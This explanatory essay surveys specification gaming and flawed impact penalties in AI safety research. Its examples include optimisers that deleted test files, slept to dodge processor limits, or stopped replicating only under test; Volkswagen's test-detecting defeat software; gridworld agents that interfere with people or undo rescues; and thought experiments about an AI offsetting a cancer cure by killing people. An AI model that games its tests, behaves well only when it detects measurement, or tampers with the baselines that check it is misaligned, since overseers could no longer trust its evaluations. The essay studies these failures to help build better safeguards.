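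Feldt's own earlier account, in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (2002), is different. Feldt reports that the programs returned "not-a-number" (NaN), a special value for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. The simulator didn't handle this value correctly, and the aircraft appeared to stop without expending any energy. Feldt doesn't explain how the NaN led to a perfect score, but a common cause is a comparison that fails. If the code adds a penalty when the force is greater than 360, it adds nothing for NaN, because any such comparison with NaN is false.

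The two accounts may be compatible. Feldt's simulator ran in Java, where a floating-point number that grows too large becomes infinity instead of returning to zero, and infinity minus infinity is NaN. Enormous forces could therefore have produced the NaN, though this is a guess. The accounts also differ on whether the aircraft landed on a runway or on a carrier. In both, the simulator reported no stress when the braking was nothing like a safe landing, which is what matters for a penalty.

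The exploit worked so well that every program in the population soon used it. A person found the fault by tracing one simulated landing step by step. Feldt then corrected the simulator, reviewed it for similar faults and restarted the experiment.

As with the robot that turns the camera away, a heavier penalty would not have stopped the exploit. Correcting the simulator stopped it and showed that the problem was hard. The published results, which presumably come from the restarted experiment, cover 80 runs with 1,000 programs each. The best program overall failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the best programs from each run failed about 1,300 on average.

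These later failures were at least visible in the score. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, examined 400 evolved programs and found that some braked light aircraft more gently but had more overruns, while others did the reverse. A penalty is supposed to allow such trades, and a designer who dislikes the balance between the two harms can change their weights.

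The correction seems to have lasted in Feldt's case, but one is not always enough. Lehman and colleagues tell of William Punch, who worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The evolutionary search found an arrangement with very low energy by placing all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next run produced another excellent result that broke a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

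An optimiser can also affect how often a simulator checks for collisions. In an experiment by Cheney and colleagues on soft robots, the simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then applied a force to push the cells out, which sent the robots across the floor. Cheney and colleagues had to raise the minimum size and change how the time step was calculated, among other changes.

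The same could happen to an impact penalty that relies on an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent stays idle. If the rollout is less precise in complicated or unusual states, an agent can make its own effects harder to measure by moving the world into such a state. Training will favour this if it lowers the penalty.

### Deleted files and sleeping programs

GenProg, which Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and others developed from 2009, uses evolution to repair faulty software. A user supplies a buggy program and a set of tests, and GenProg produces altered versions until one passes all the tests. In one series of experiments, the fitness function rewarded programs whose output was close to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files.

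After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers found that they were still clearly broken. One of them had deleted all the files that held the correct output. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, explains that the test compared the program's output with a trusted file. The program deleted that file and wrote nothing, so the comparison found no difference. Lehman and colleagues add that the other programs in the population got perfect scores too, because the files were now missing for them as well.

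In the notation of the impact penalty, d(s; s′), the program's output is the actual state s and the trusted file is the baseline s′. Suppose d counts wrong lines and a faulty program gets 30 wrong. The researchers hoped evolution would reduce d to zero by correcting those lines, which changes s. Deleting the trusted file also reduces d to zero, but by changing s′, and can take a single command.

An impact penalty has this weakness whenever the agent can edit the stored data used for its baseline. For a starting-state baseline, that data may be a photograph of the room or a list of files with their contents. For an inaction baseline, it may be the record from which the rollout starts. An agent that has broken a vase could lower its measured change by removing the vase from the stored data, without repairing the damage.

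Mutated programs often get stuck in endless loops, so the GenProg researchers limited how much processor time each program could use. GenProg then evolved programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, but it delays whoever is waiting for it as long as an endless loop would. The processor-time reading was accurate, but the researchers cared about delay, and processor time tracked delay only when stuck programs kept computing. A limit on elapsed time would catch both sleeping and looping programs.

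In another case, two pieces of test software encoded the result of a run differently, so a crash registered as a pass. GenProg produced a program that always crashed. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs in the cases they describe.

Weimer suggests checking, before anyone uses a test, whether an empty program, a program that loops forever or one that always crashes could pass it. A test that passes whenever some forbidden text is absent from the output fails the first check, because an empty program outputs nothing.

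These checks don't carry over easily to impact penalties. An empty program should fail a sorting test, but an agent that does nothing should have a measured change of zero. Careful behaviour and a missing reading give the same number. Feldt became suspicious because his programs were too good too soon, whereas a designer who sees a penalty near zero may assume the agent is being careful. A more useful check is to cause known damage on purpose and see whether the measured change goes up.

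Treating a missing or undefined reading as the largest possible change would also help. An agent that deleted the baseline or produced a NaN would then receive the maximum penalty. The rule doesn't help against a false reading that looks normal. If GenProg's program had overwritten the trusted file with a copy of its own wrong output, the comparison would have found two identical files. To prevent this, the designer has to keep the baseline where the agent cannot change it.

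Protecting the files does not ensure that the tests cover everything the program should do. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective on GenProg and its successors, that it is always possible to construct a program that meets a partial specification but not the full, unwritten one. Researchers now commonly check repairs with tests that were not used in the search and with many generated inputs, and they usually also compare the repairs with a human programmer's fix. The problem persists with newer methods, and language-model agents that target their graders have made it more pressing.

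### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

In the cases so far, the optimiser interfered with a reading or found a gap in it. A measure can also fail when the reading is correct but the designer takes it only during a test. Lehman and colleagues describe the best example, an experiment by Charles Ofria, who co-developed the digital evolution platform Avida.

Ofria studied small programs that compete for space in a computer's memory and copy themselves with random errors, or mutations. He wanted to know how populations adapt when mutations are frequent. An organism in such conditions can benefit from replicating faster or from becoming robust, so that mutations do less damage to its descendants. Caltech summarises the research as "survival of the flattest", meaning that when mutations are common enough, a slow but robust population can beat a faster one that mutations easily harm.

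To study robustness alone, Ofria had to stop the organisms from getting faster. The system let them execute their code more quickly if they performed certain computational tasks. He paused the system at every mutation and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system removed it; otherwise, it went back into the population. The parent's rate was the baseline, and removal was the penalty for exceeding it.

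At first the replication rates stayed constant, as Ofria had intended, but then they began to rise again. He eventually discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and that some had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Their measured replication rate was zero, so the system never removed them. In the main environment, where the inputs varied, they performed the tasks and replicated faster than their parents.

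His first fix was to draw the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment, so that the inputs no longer distinguished the two. This helped, but the rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test. If it passed, it could still benefit from the task in the main environment.

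This works even though half of these mutants die, because the system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred. Suppose that a task doubles the replication rate. A mutant that always performs it fails the test, but one that performs it half the time has a 50% chance of passing and, if it survives, replicates at about 1.5 times the old rate on average. Its exact copies have no new mutation, so they inherit the advantage without being tested, and one survivor is enough to spread it even if many other mutants die.

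More tests would have made this harder but would not have stopped it. An organism that performs the task with probability p passes k independent tests with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.5, its chance of passing ten tests is less than one in a thousand. With p = 0.05, the chance is about 60%, and the organism still gains 5% in speed. Ten tests would therefore have made the gains smaller and slower to appear.

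The problem comes partly from the pass-or-fail rule. An impact penalty that subtracts an amount for each unit of change can work with occasional tests, provided the agent cannot recognise them. If the designer measures one run in 100 and applies 100 times the usual penalty in that run, the expected penalty is the same as if every run were measured. An agent that does damage in half its runs then incurs, on average, half the penalty it would incur for doing the same damage in every run. But if the agent can recognise the measured runs, it can behave well in those and avoid the penalty entirely, however large it is.

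Ofria's final fix, which worked, dropped the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent, in the environment where the organisms lived, and as the system ran he removed any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. He now measured the same rate he wanted to hold down, so an organism could lower its measured rate only by replicating more slowly. Ofria could do this because he controlled the organisms' whole world and could observe each of them throughout its life.

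### The Volkswagen defeat device

Regulators cannot check every car's exhaust on every journey, so for a long time they relied on laboratory tests. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of using software that made its diesel cars run clean only during those tests.

The pollutants were nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and are linked to asthma attacks and other health problems. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned on the full emissions controls only when it detected an emissions test. In normal driving the controls were less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times as much NOx as the standard allows. Yacobucci (2015), in a note for the US Congress, gives a range of 10 to 40 times and reports that, according to the EPA, Volkswagen had admitted installing the software in nearly half a million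 vehicles. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* gives a figure of about 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008. The notice covered four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015.

Laboratory conditions make an emissions test easy to recognise. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, so the wheels turn for many minutes without anyone moving the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The car's computer already received all of these signals for other purposes.

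The table shows why the laboratory reading was useless against such software. It gives emissions as multiples of the legal limit and uses the EPA's upper figure for the road.

| Emissions controls | NOx in the laboratory (d) | NOx on the road (h) |
|---|---|---|
| Always reduced | 40 | 40 |
| Full only during a test | 1 | 40 |
| Always full | 1 | 1 |

To pass the test, a manufacturer has to avoid the first row. The test gives it no reason to prefer the third row to the second, and if running the full controls has any drawback for the manufacturer, it has a reason to choose the second. Moving from the first row to the second games the test, because the laboratory reading falls from 40 to 1 while the NOx on the road stays at 40.

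Both the software and the code of Ofria's organisms responded to a signal present only during testing, so the results did not show how they behaved at other times. But nobody intended the organisms to stop replicating. Mutations produced code that happened to stop on certain inputs, and that code spread because Ofria's rule removed its competitors. At Volkswagen, people designed the software and knew which tests it had to pass.

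This difference affects what can be done about the problem. The Clean Air Act's ban on defeat devices can deter engineers and managers, though a ban has no effect on mutation. People can also prepare for a test they expect next year, which evolution can't do because it selects only on past results. But a measure is no safer when nobody intends to game it. Blind selection found a flaw in Feldt's simulator that Feldt didn't know about, and every program in the population came to use it without anyone having to understand it.

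The two cases also differ in what happens after a failure. Ofria's system removed only the mutant that failed, so a strategy that failed half the time could still succeed. Volkswagen's defeat software was in hundreds of thousands of cars, and if it had reduced emissions controls at random, a single bad result could have led regulators to investigate all of them. Randomised behaviour is therefore a better strategy for an evolving population than for a manufacturer, at least when the regulator follows up on bad results.

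### Testing on the road

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, analysed the emissions of Volkswagen diesels on the road, outside the official test. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, their results raised questions that led the EPA and the California Air Resources Board to the software. NOx emissions were high both in older cars, which trapped NOx in a catalyst, and in newer ones, which treated the exhaust with urea. Because both systems passed in the laboratory but failed on the road, a weakness in one technology is an unlikely explanation.

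The EPA changed its own tests within a week of the notice. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reports that the agency wrote to car manufacturers to say it was adding evaluations designed to look for defeat devices to its confirmatory testing. This resembles Ofria's randomised inputs, because a manufacturer can program a car to recognise a procedure it knows in advance but has more difficulty with one that varies.

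On-road testing goes further by measuring the exhaust with a portable instrument while someone drives the car in traffic. The steering wheel moves and the speed follows no fixed schedule, so software like Volkswagen's would not recognise the test. A manufacturer therefore has to make the emissions controls work in at least the kind of driving the test covers. The European Union has required such tests for new car models since 2017.

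A manufacturer could still cheat an on-road test, because the test covers a small part of a car's life, under conditions that the rules limit. It could program the car to detect signs of the test, such as the instrument's added weight, or to reduce the emission controls at temperatures outside the permitted range. The equivalent of Ofria's final repair would be a sensor that records NOx on every journey. That would remove the difference between the test and normal use, but regulators would then depend on a sensor inside the car and on the manufacturer's software, and would have to make sure that neither could report a false zero.

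## Stopping other people's changes: the sushi belt and SafeLife

Even an accurate reading can produce a bad penalty if the formula compares it with a bad baseline. The starting-state baseline is the easiest to use, since it requires only a record of how things were when the agent began. But it penalizes the agent for changes that other people make, which encourages the agent to interfere. In the earlier example, the robot has a reason to take the apple away from the person who would eat it.

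### The sushi belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a gridworld modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. After every action by the agent, the belt carries a dish one square to the right. If the dish reaches the end, a hungry person eats it. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. On the way, it can leave the dish alone, or it can step into the dish's square and push the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps, and there is no penalty for moving, so they earn the same task reward.

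In a simplified version, the dish can be in six conditions: on its first belt square, on a later belt square, on one of three floor squares, or eaten. All six are reachable at the start. After pushing the dish onto the floor, the agent can move it around there or put it back on the later belt square, but cannot return it to the first square. Five conditions are still reachable, so relative reachability gives a measured change of 1/6. Once the person has eaten the sushi, only one condition is reachable, and the measured change is 5/6.

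| Route | Task reward | Relative reachability | Unreachability | The person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the dish | 50 | 0.83 | 1 | eats |
| Push the dish off the belt | 50 | 0.17 | 1 | goes hungry |

With relative reachability, the agent's penalised reward is 50 − 0.83β if it leaves the dish alone and 50 − 0.17β if it pushes the dish away, so pushing earns more at any penalty weight β above zero.

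The experiments used tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state and updates it from experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with decreasing random exploration and none in the last 1,000. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300, kept the one that performed best, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

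Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 on the scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. They usually left the dish alone, though their reward gave them no reason to. With the starting-state baseline, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0. This was their score at the best of the eight weights, so tuning the penalty could not have prevented the interference. With either of the inaction baselines, the same measures brought agents close to 1, though the plain inaction baseline can lead an agent to undo its own good result. The starting-state result meets the test for gaming because the agent lowers its measured change, the person loses a meal, and the preference for this route disappears when β is zero.

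The cruder unreachability measure caused no interference on the sushi belt, but only because the agent loses the starting state whatever it does. The measure is therefore at its maximum on both routes and cannot affect the choice between them. If the agent could switch the belt off before the dish moved, the starting state would stay reachable. Unreachability would then be 0 with the belt off and 1 with it running, so this measure would reward interference too.

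### The pallet

Turner and colleagues found the same behaviour in a level taken from Leech and colleagues (2018). A pallet moves left towards a person, and the agent stops the pallet if it touches it. The agent earns 1 for reaching its goal, with the hidden deduction of 2 if it stops the pallet. Of seven kinds of agent, including one with no penalty, only the AUP variant with a starting-state baseline stopped the pallet. This agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level, so the cause was not a wrong prediction.

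The variant did as well as full AUP in three of the other four levels, so a designer who tested it only on those three would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the baseline.

Turner and colleagues point out that choosing a baseline means assuming the world is in good order at a particular time. For the starting-state baseline, that time is when the agent begins, which is reasonable for a tidy room in which nothing else moves. Shah and colleagues (2019) make a similar assumption when they infer people's preferences from how the world is arranged at the start, and Krakovna and colleagues expect their method to cause interference wherever the world changes by itself.

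### SafeLife

The sushi and pallet levels were designed to expose one failure, so they show that interference can happen but provide little evidence about richer settings. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update at once. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead.

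These rules produce both stable and moving patterns. A two-by-two block never changes, because each of its cells has three live neighbours. A horizontal row of three becomes a vertical one at the next step, because the end cells have one live neighbour each and die, while the cells above and below the middle have three and come to life. The following step turns it back into a horizontal row.

In SafeLife, an agent walks around such a grid and can add or remove live cells next to it. Depending on the level, it earns 1 point for each red cell it removes or 3 points for each live cell it creates on a marked square. It also earns 1 point for reaching the exit. Green patterns don't affect the reward and are easy to destroy. According to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), which later tested AUP in SafeLife, an agent can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching it, because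 cells next to the agent neither come to life nor die.

Some levels also contain spawners, which randomly create live cells around themselves. The resulting yellow patterns keep changing, and they grow back if the agent walks through them.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents with a simple starting-state penalty, though they did not expect it to work well in changing levels. An agent loses λ points whenever a cell changes from its starting state and gets λ back whenever a cell returns to it. Cells that hold the agent or its goals are exempt. The agent therefore loses λ for every yellow cell that appears on empty ground and gets λ back for each one it clears away. At λ = 0.5, clearing two yellow cells gains the agent as many points as removing one red cell, which is its actual task. If the agent destroys the spawner, it avoids all the later penalties.

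To measure the real side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compared the grid at the end of a run with the grid as it would have been without the agent. Because spawners act at random, they averaged each grid over 1,000 successive states. For each colour, they then calculated how much live matter would have to move, and how far, to turn one average into the other. A score of 0 means no side effect, and 1 is the maximum. For yellow cells, chance alone produces a score of about 0.1.

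The table gives the average results for levels with spawners, over 100 levels that each agent played ten times.

| Task | λ | Share of task done | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove red cells | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Create live cells | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
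| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

In the removal task, a penalty of 0.5 slightly reduced the damage to green patterns but raised the yellow score from chance level to 0.91. Yellow patterns normally grow back, and the measurement covers 1,000 states, so a brief disturbance would barely have affected the score. The high score suggests that the agents destroyed the spawners. Wainwright and Eckersley report that, in an otherwise empty region, such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them create new patterns.

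Without a penalty, the agents also left a removal level much sooner, after 131 steps on average, but with λ = 0.5 they stayed for 988 of a possible 1,000. Leaving one level starts another, where new yellow cells soon lead to more penalties, so an agent that has already cleared its surroundings does better by staying.

Wainwright and Eckersley conclude that the penalty makes agents less safe towards yellow patterns, but the evidence comes mostly from the removal task. In the creation task, the yellow score rose only at λ = 1.5, when the agents did almost none of their task, and it varied widely between runs. Perhaps agents that train to remove red cells learn more easily to remove yellow ones too. In the removal task, the yellow score's return to 0.11 at λ = 1.5 is not a success, because those agents completed only 1% of the task.

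In levels without spawners, the same penalty somewhat reduced damage to green patterns. At λ = 1, the green score fell from 0.27 to 0.19 in the removal task and from 0.35 to 0.21 in the creation task, with a small loss of performance. But in levels where the agent only had to find the exit, past both oscillating green patterns and spawned yellow ones, a penalty of just 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to green patterns.

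A more capable agent could interfere over a much wider area. *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* calls this problem "clinginess" and describes an agent that takes precautions everywhere it can reach, because anyone's actions, or small indirect effects of its own, might add to its penalty.

### A definition of interference

In these examples, it is obvious that the agent should have left things alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a definition that applies more generally. They remove the task reward, so that the agent receives only the term meant to prevent side effects. Let b(s) be that term in state s (for a penalty, b is negative), and let W be its expected discounted total under a policy π from the starting state s₀:

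W(π) = E[b(s₀) + γ·b(s₁) + γ²·b(s₂) + …]

Let π′ be a baseline policy that represents the default, such as doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if some policy π has W(π) > W(π′). An agent with no task should gain nothing by departing from the default. In the simplified sushi example, the idle agent ends with −0.83β and the agent that pushes the dish away ends with −0.17β, so there is an interference incentive.

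Krakovna and colleagues apply the definition to a method of their own. They argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same world. A robot that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. They therefore add a bonus for the ability to complete possible future tasks:

b(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and each task is to reach one particular state. In a deterministic world, Vᵢ(s) is γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to get there and 0 if it never can. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that, as if each step had a small chance of being the last.

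By itself, this bonus encourages interference. Take a world with only two states, a meal uneaten and a meal eaten. By default, a person eats the meal at the first step, and nobody can bring it back. The agent can instead take the meal away and keep it uneaten for good. Write F(0) for the probability that the future task needs the uneaten meal and F(1) for the probability that it needs the eaten one. Leaving out the first state's bonus and a factor of γβ, which are the same for both policies, the totals are

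- default: F(1)
- taking the meal away: F(0) + γ·F(1)

The second total is larger whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)·F(1). If γ is 0.99 and both tasks are equally likely, the totals are 0.5 and 0.995. The incentive disappears only if the task that needs the eaten meal is at least 100 times as likely as the other. More generally, the bonus creates an interference incentive unless the baseline policy already earns the maximum bonus.

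### Counting only what would have remained possible

The fix adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. The real agent earns the bonus for a future task only if the reference agent could complete it too, and only once the slower of the two has finished. If the two agents need n and n′ steps, the value of the task is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′.

In the meal example, the reference agent has let the person eat, so it can never reach the uneaten meal, and keeping the meal earns nothing. Interfering slightly lowers the total, because it leaves the agent one step further from the eaten state. The totals are now 0.5 for the default and 0.495 for taking the meal away.

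In any deterministic world, the repaired bonus gives the agent no incentive to interfere. For each task, the agent can get at most γⁿ′, the reference agent's value, and it gets that much by following the baseline policy. Krakovna and colleagues show that the incentives are then the same as under relative reachability, so the repair comes from the baseline, not from the idea of future tasks.

They tested the method in a new version of the sushi level in which the route through the dish is longer than the direct one. In the 2018 level, the penalty only had to break a tie. In the new version, agents with the unrepaired bonus took the longer route and interfered in every episode, while those that used the reference agent never did. When the values were estimated by a small neural network rather than calculated exactly, agents interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the reference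 agent and 0.05 times with it.

The proof doesn't cover worlds that involve chance. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person, but it shouldn't break the vase in the other 90% of cases either. Suppose a simulator draws the person's behaviour separately for the real agent and the reference agent. If the agent does nothing, both vases survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it keeps the person out, its own vase always survives, so both survive with probability 0.9. The agent therefore expects more reward from a future task that needs the vase if it interferes.

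The incentive disappears if the same chance events happen in both runs. The vases then survive or break together, and doing nothing also gives 0.9. Krakovna and colleagues suggest defining interference this way, but they don't see how to implement it outside a simulator, because nobody can replay the same chance events there without the agent. The same difficulty arises at every step of a SafeLife level with a spawner.

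### Bad defaults and people who react

Sometimes the default outcome is terrible and an agent ought to prevent it. In the comments on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a reader asks whether an impact measure should judge how good its baseline is. Krakovna, who posts as Vika, replies that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen. It is meant to filter out effects the agent didn't cause, and deciding what should happen would usually require human input for each environment. On this view, a fatal accident that would have happened without the agent is not part of the agent's impact. A designer who wants the agent to prevent accidents has to make that part of the task.

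Deciding what the agent caused is harder when people react to it. If the agent moves a vase and a person then chooses to break it, the vase would not have been broken without the agent. Penalising the agent for this gives it a reason to control what people do. But *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* warns that if the measure exempts everything people do, the agent can avoid the penalty by getting people to do the damage for it. A commenter on the post doubts that penalising the agent for people's actions would lead it to immobilise them, since that would be a very large effect, and thinks it might instead discourage undue influence. The post leaves the trade-off unresolved. A measure would have to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who simply decides to, which the post suggests is unlikely to be possible without value judgements about which kinds of influence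 are acceptable.

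## Undoing the good result: the rescued vase

The inaction baseline prevents interference, but it causes a new problem when the agent's task is to prevent something that would otherwise have happened. If the agent succeeds, the world differs from the baseline, and the agent is penalized at every step until it removes the difference. It can therefore score higher by collecting its reward and then undoing its work, which is called offsetting. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot rewarded for rescuing things people have thrown away by mistake. It might rescue a vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away.

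Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld to test for this. A conveyor belt carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and moving doesn't reduce its reward. Each run lasts 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and leave it there. Agents with no impact penalty nearly always did so and scored 0.98 out of 1.

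In the inaction baseline, nobody rescues the vase and it breaks. Suppose the measured change is 0.3 for every step the vase spends off the belt and β is 10, so the agent receives a penalty of 3 per step. If it keeps the vase safe for the remaining 18 steps, it ends with 50 − 54 = −4. If it puts the vase back after 3 steps, it ends with 50 − 9 = 41, and the vase breaks as it would have anyway. An agent that never touches the vase gets 0, so keeping the vase safe, which is what the designer wants, scores lowest of the three.

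### Raising the penalty

A designer who sees the robot break the vase might think the penalty is too weak. The table shows the same example at different values of β.

| β | Keep the vase | Put it back after 3 steps | Never touch it | Gain from putting it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 44.6 | 49.1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | −4 | 41 | 0 | 45 |
| 30 | −112 | 23 | 0 | 135 |
| 60 | −274 | −4 | 0 | 270 |

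Putting the vase back avoids 15 steps of penalty, so the agent gains 0.3 × 15 × β, or 4.5β, which grows with the penalty weight β. When β is above about 56, the penalty for even a brief rescue exceeds the reward, and the agent leaves the vase on the belt. The vase therefore breaks at every β above zero.

A common way to choose the weight β is to start with one so high that the agent does nothing and then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warn that the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. In the vase example, lowering β takes the agent straight from ignoring the vase to rescuing and then breaking it, so no value of β produces the useful behavior the designer is looking for.

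In this gridworld, the agent loses no reward by undoing the rescue. If putting the vase back reduced its reward by 10, the agent would do so only when 4.5β exceeded 10, or β exceeded about 2.2. A designer who tested the agent at β = 1 would see it keep the vase. If the designer then raised β to 10 to be more careful, the agent would start breaking vases.

### Which measures reward offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues tried the inaction baseline with eight versions of the deviation measure, which differ in whether they discount and whether they count gains as well as losses.

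A simplified level shows why these choices matter. The vase can be on the belt, off the belt or broken. Suppose it has already broken in the baseline, while the agent has it safely off the belt and would need three steps to break it. The third column of the table gives the measured change at that moment, with a reachability discount of 0.99, and the last column gives the behaviour in the actual experiments.

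| Measure | Counts | Measured change | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | | 0.03 | puts the vase back |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | | 0 | keeps it |
| Relative reachability, discounted | losses | 0.01 | puts it back |
| Relative reachability, discounted | losses and gains | 0.67 | puts it back |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | losses | 0 | keeps it |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | losses and gains | 0.67 | puts it back |
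| Attainable utility, discounted | losses | depends on the auxiliary rewards | sometimes keeps it |
| Attainable utility, discounted | losses and gains | depends on the auxiliary rewards | puts it back |

The discounted measures penalize the agent because a broken vase is three steps away instead of already present. The loss is 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.03, which relative reachability averages over the three states. Putting the vase back loses the agent no reward, so even this small penalty is enough to make the agent do it. Agents with discounted unreachability or discounted relative reachability scored 0 even at their best penalty weight.

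Without discounting, an agent with a whole vase can still reach all three states, so it has lost nothing and has nothing to offset. If the measure also counts gains, the problem returns, because a whole vase lets the agent reach two states that it could not reach in the baseline. The mixed result for attainable utility is probably an accident of training; Krakovna and colleagues suspect that the learning had not fully converged.

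The undiscounted measure that counts only losses therefore passes, but it ignores every change the agent could reverse. A robot could leave all the furniture in the garden without penalty, as long as it could carry the furniture back in. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a designer who also wants to penalize reversible changes needs a different baseline.

The starting-state baseline passes this level with every measure, because the vase was whole at the start. It failed on the sushi belt, which works in almost the same way. In both levels, a belt carries an object towards an irreversible end, and the agent can take the object off. The starting-state baseline favours taking it off, and the inaction baseline favours leaving it on. People want the vase to be saved and the sushi to reach the end, but the agent cannot learn this from how the belt moves.

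### The same result from a second group

Turner and colleagues ran their seven agents on Offset, their version of the level. The agent earns a reward of 1 for rescuing the vase, and the hidden score falls by 2 if it puts the vase back on the belt. Two agents put it back, both using an inaction baseline. One was penalized with discounted relative reachability, and the other with a variant of AUP. The other five did not put it back, including the agent with no penalty and the full AUP agent, which uses the stepwise inaction baseline.

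Full AUP and the failing variant plan with the same perfect model, auxiliary rewards and penalty weight. They differ only in the baseline, so the baseline is fairly clearly the cause of the failure. The agent with no penalty had no reason to put the vase back, so the result also meets the test for gaming.

Offset has no goal square, so the run continues after the agent has earned its reward. The other four levels end when the agent reaches the goal, which leaves no time to undo anything, and the AUP variant with an inaction baseline passed all four. Tests that always stop when the task is complete would never reveal this failure.

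### Curing cancer without changing the death rate

Offsetting also appears in a thought experiment about much more powerful AI. In *low impact*, an entry from the AI alignment website Arbital, an AI must cure cancer while keeping the world as close as possible to how it would be if the AI did nothing. The cure lowers the death rate, so the AI could kill as many people as it had saved to bring the rate back to the baseline.

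Suppose the cure saves a million people a year and the formula compares only the total number of deaths. The measured change is a million after the cure and zero once the AI has killed a million others. This is worse than the gridworld case, where the agent leaves the vase as it would have been, because a million people die who would have lived if the AI had done nothing. A more detailed formula could count each person whose fate differs from the baseline. Killing a million others would then double the measured change to two million, but the AI could still reduce it to zero by making sure the cured patients died anyway.

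The obvious repair, exempting everything that follows from completing the task, allows too much, according to the Arbital entry. An AI told to paint all cars pink shouldn't have to obscure people's vision to stop them noticing the new colour. But if it painted the cars with tiny machines that go on copying themselves, the exemption would cover the copying too. The entry considers exempting only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have, which would cover people seeing the pink cars but not the spread of the machines. However, if a typical shutdown of a nuclear plant released some radioactivity, this narrower exemption would cover the release, even though an AI shutting down the plant should try to prevent it.

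Armstrong and Levinstein propose a narrower exemption. Their penalty measures how much the world with the AI switched on differs from the world where it was never switched on. They observe that people usually can't list the bad effects in advance but know much more clearly which good effect they want, so they leave that effect out of the comparison.

In their example, an AI gives stock-market advice. A year later, its owners will announce that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold. The penalty compares only worlds in which the owners make this announcement, some with the AI on and some with it off. The owners are rich in all of these worlds, so the AI wouldn't lower its penalty by making them poor again.

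The method requires a reasonable chance of the good result without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that when the AI is off, its advice could be replaced by a random choice among a thousand stocks, and that choice would pick the best stock one time in a thousand. A random choice among molecules would almost never cure cancer, so the comparison would be with a world so strange that being close to it would give little assurance of safety.

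Armstrong and Levinstein have another proposal for cases where the desired effect is very large. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a single low-impact AI would not help to deflect it, because the collision is part of its baseline. The designers instead give the job to two AIs. Each works out one of the two coordinates for aiming a laser, and each counts its impact only in worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so neither AI has any impact to offset. But both are actually on, so the laser hits the asteroid. They note that this fails if the AIs can move around and discover each other.

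### Offsetting that people want

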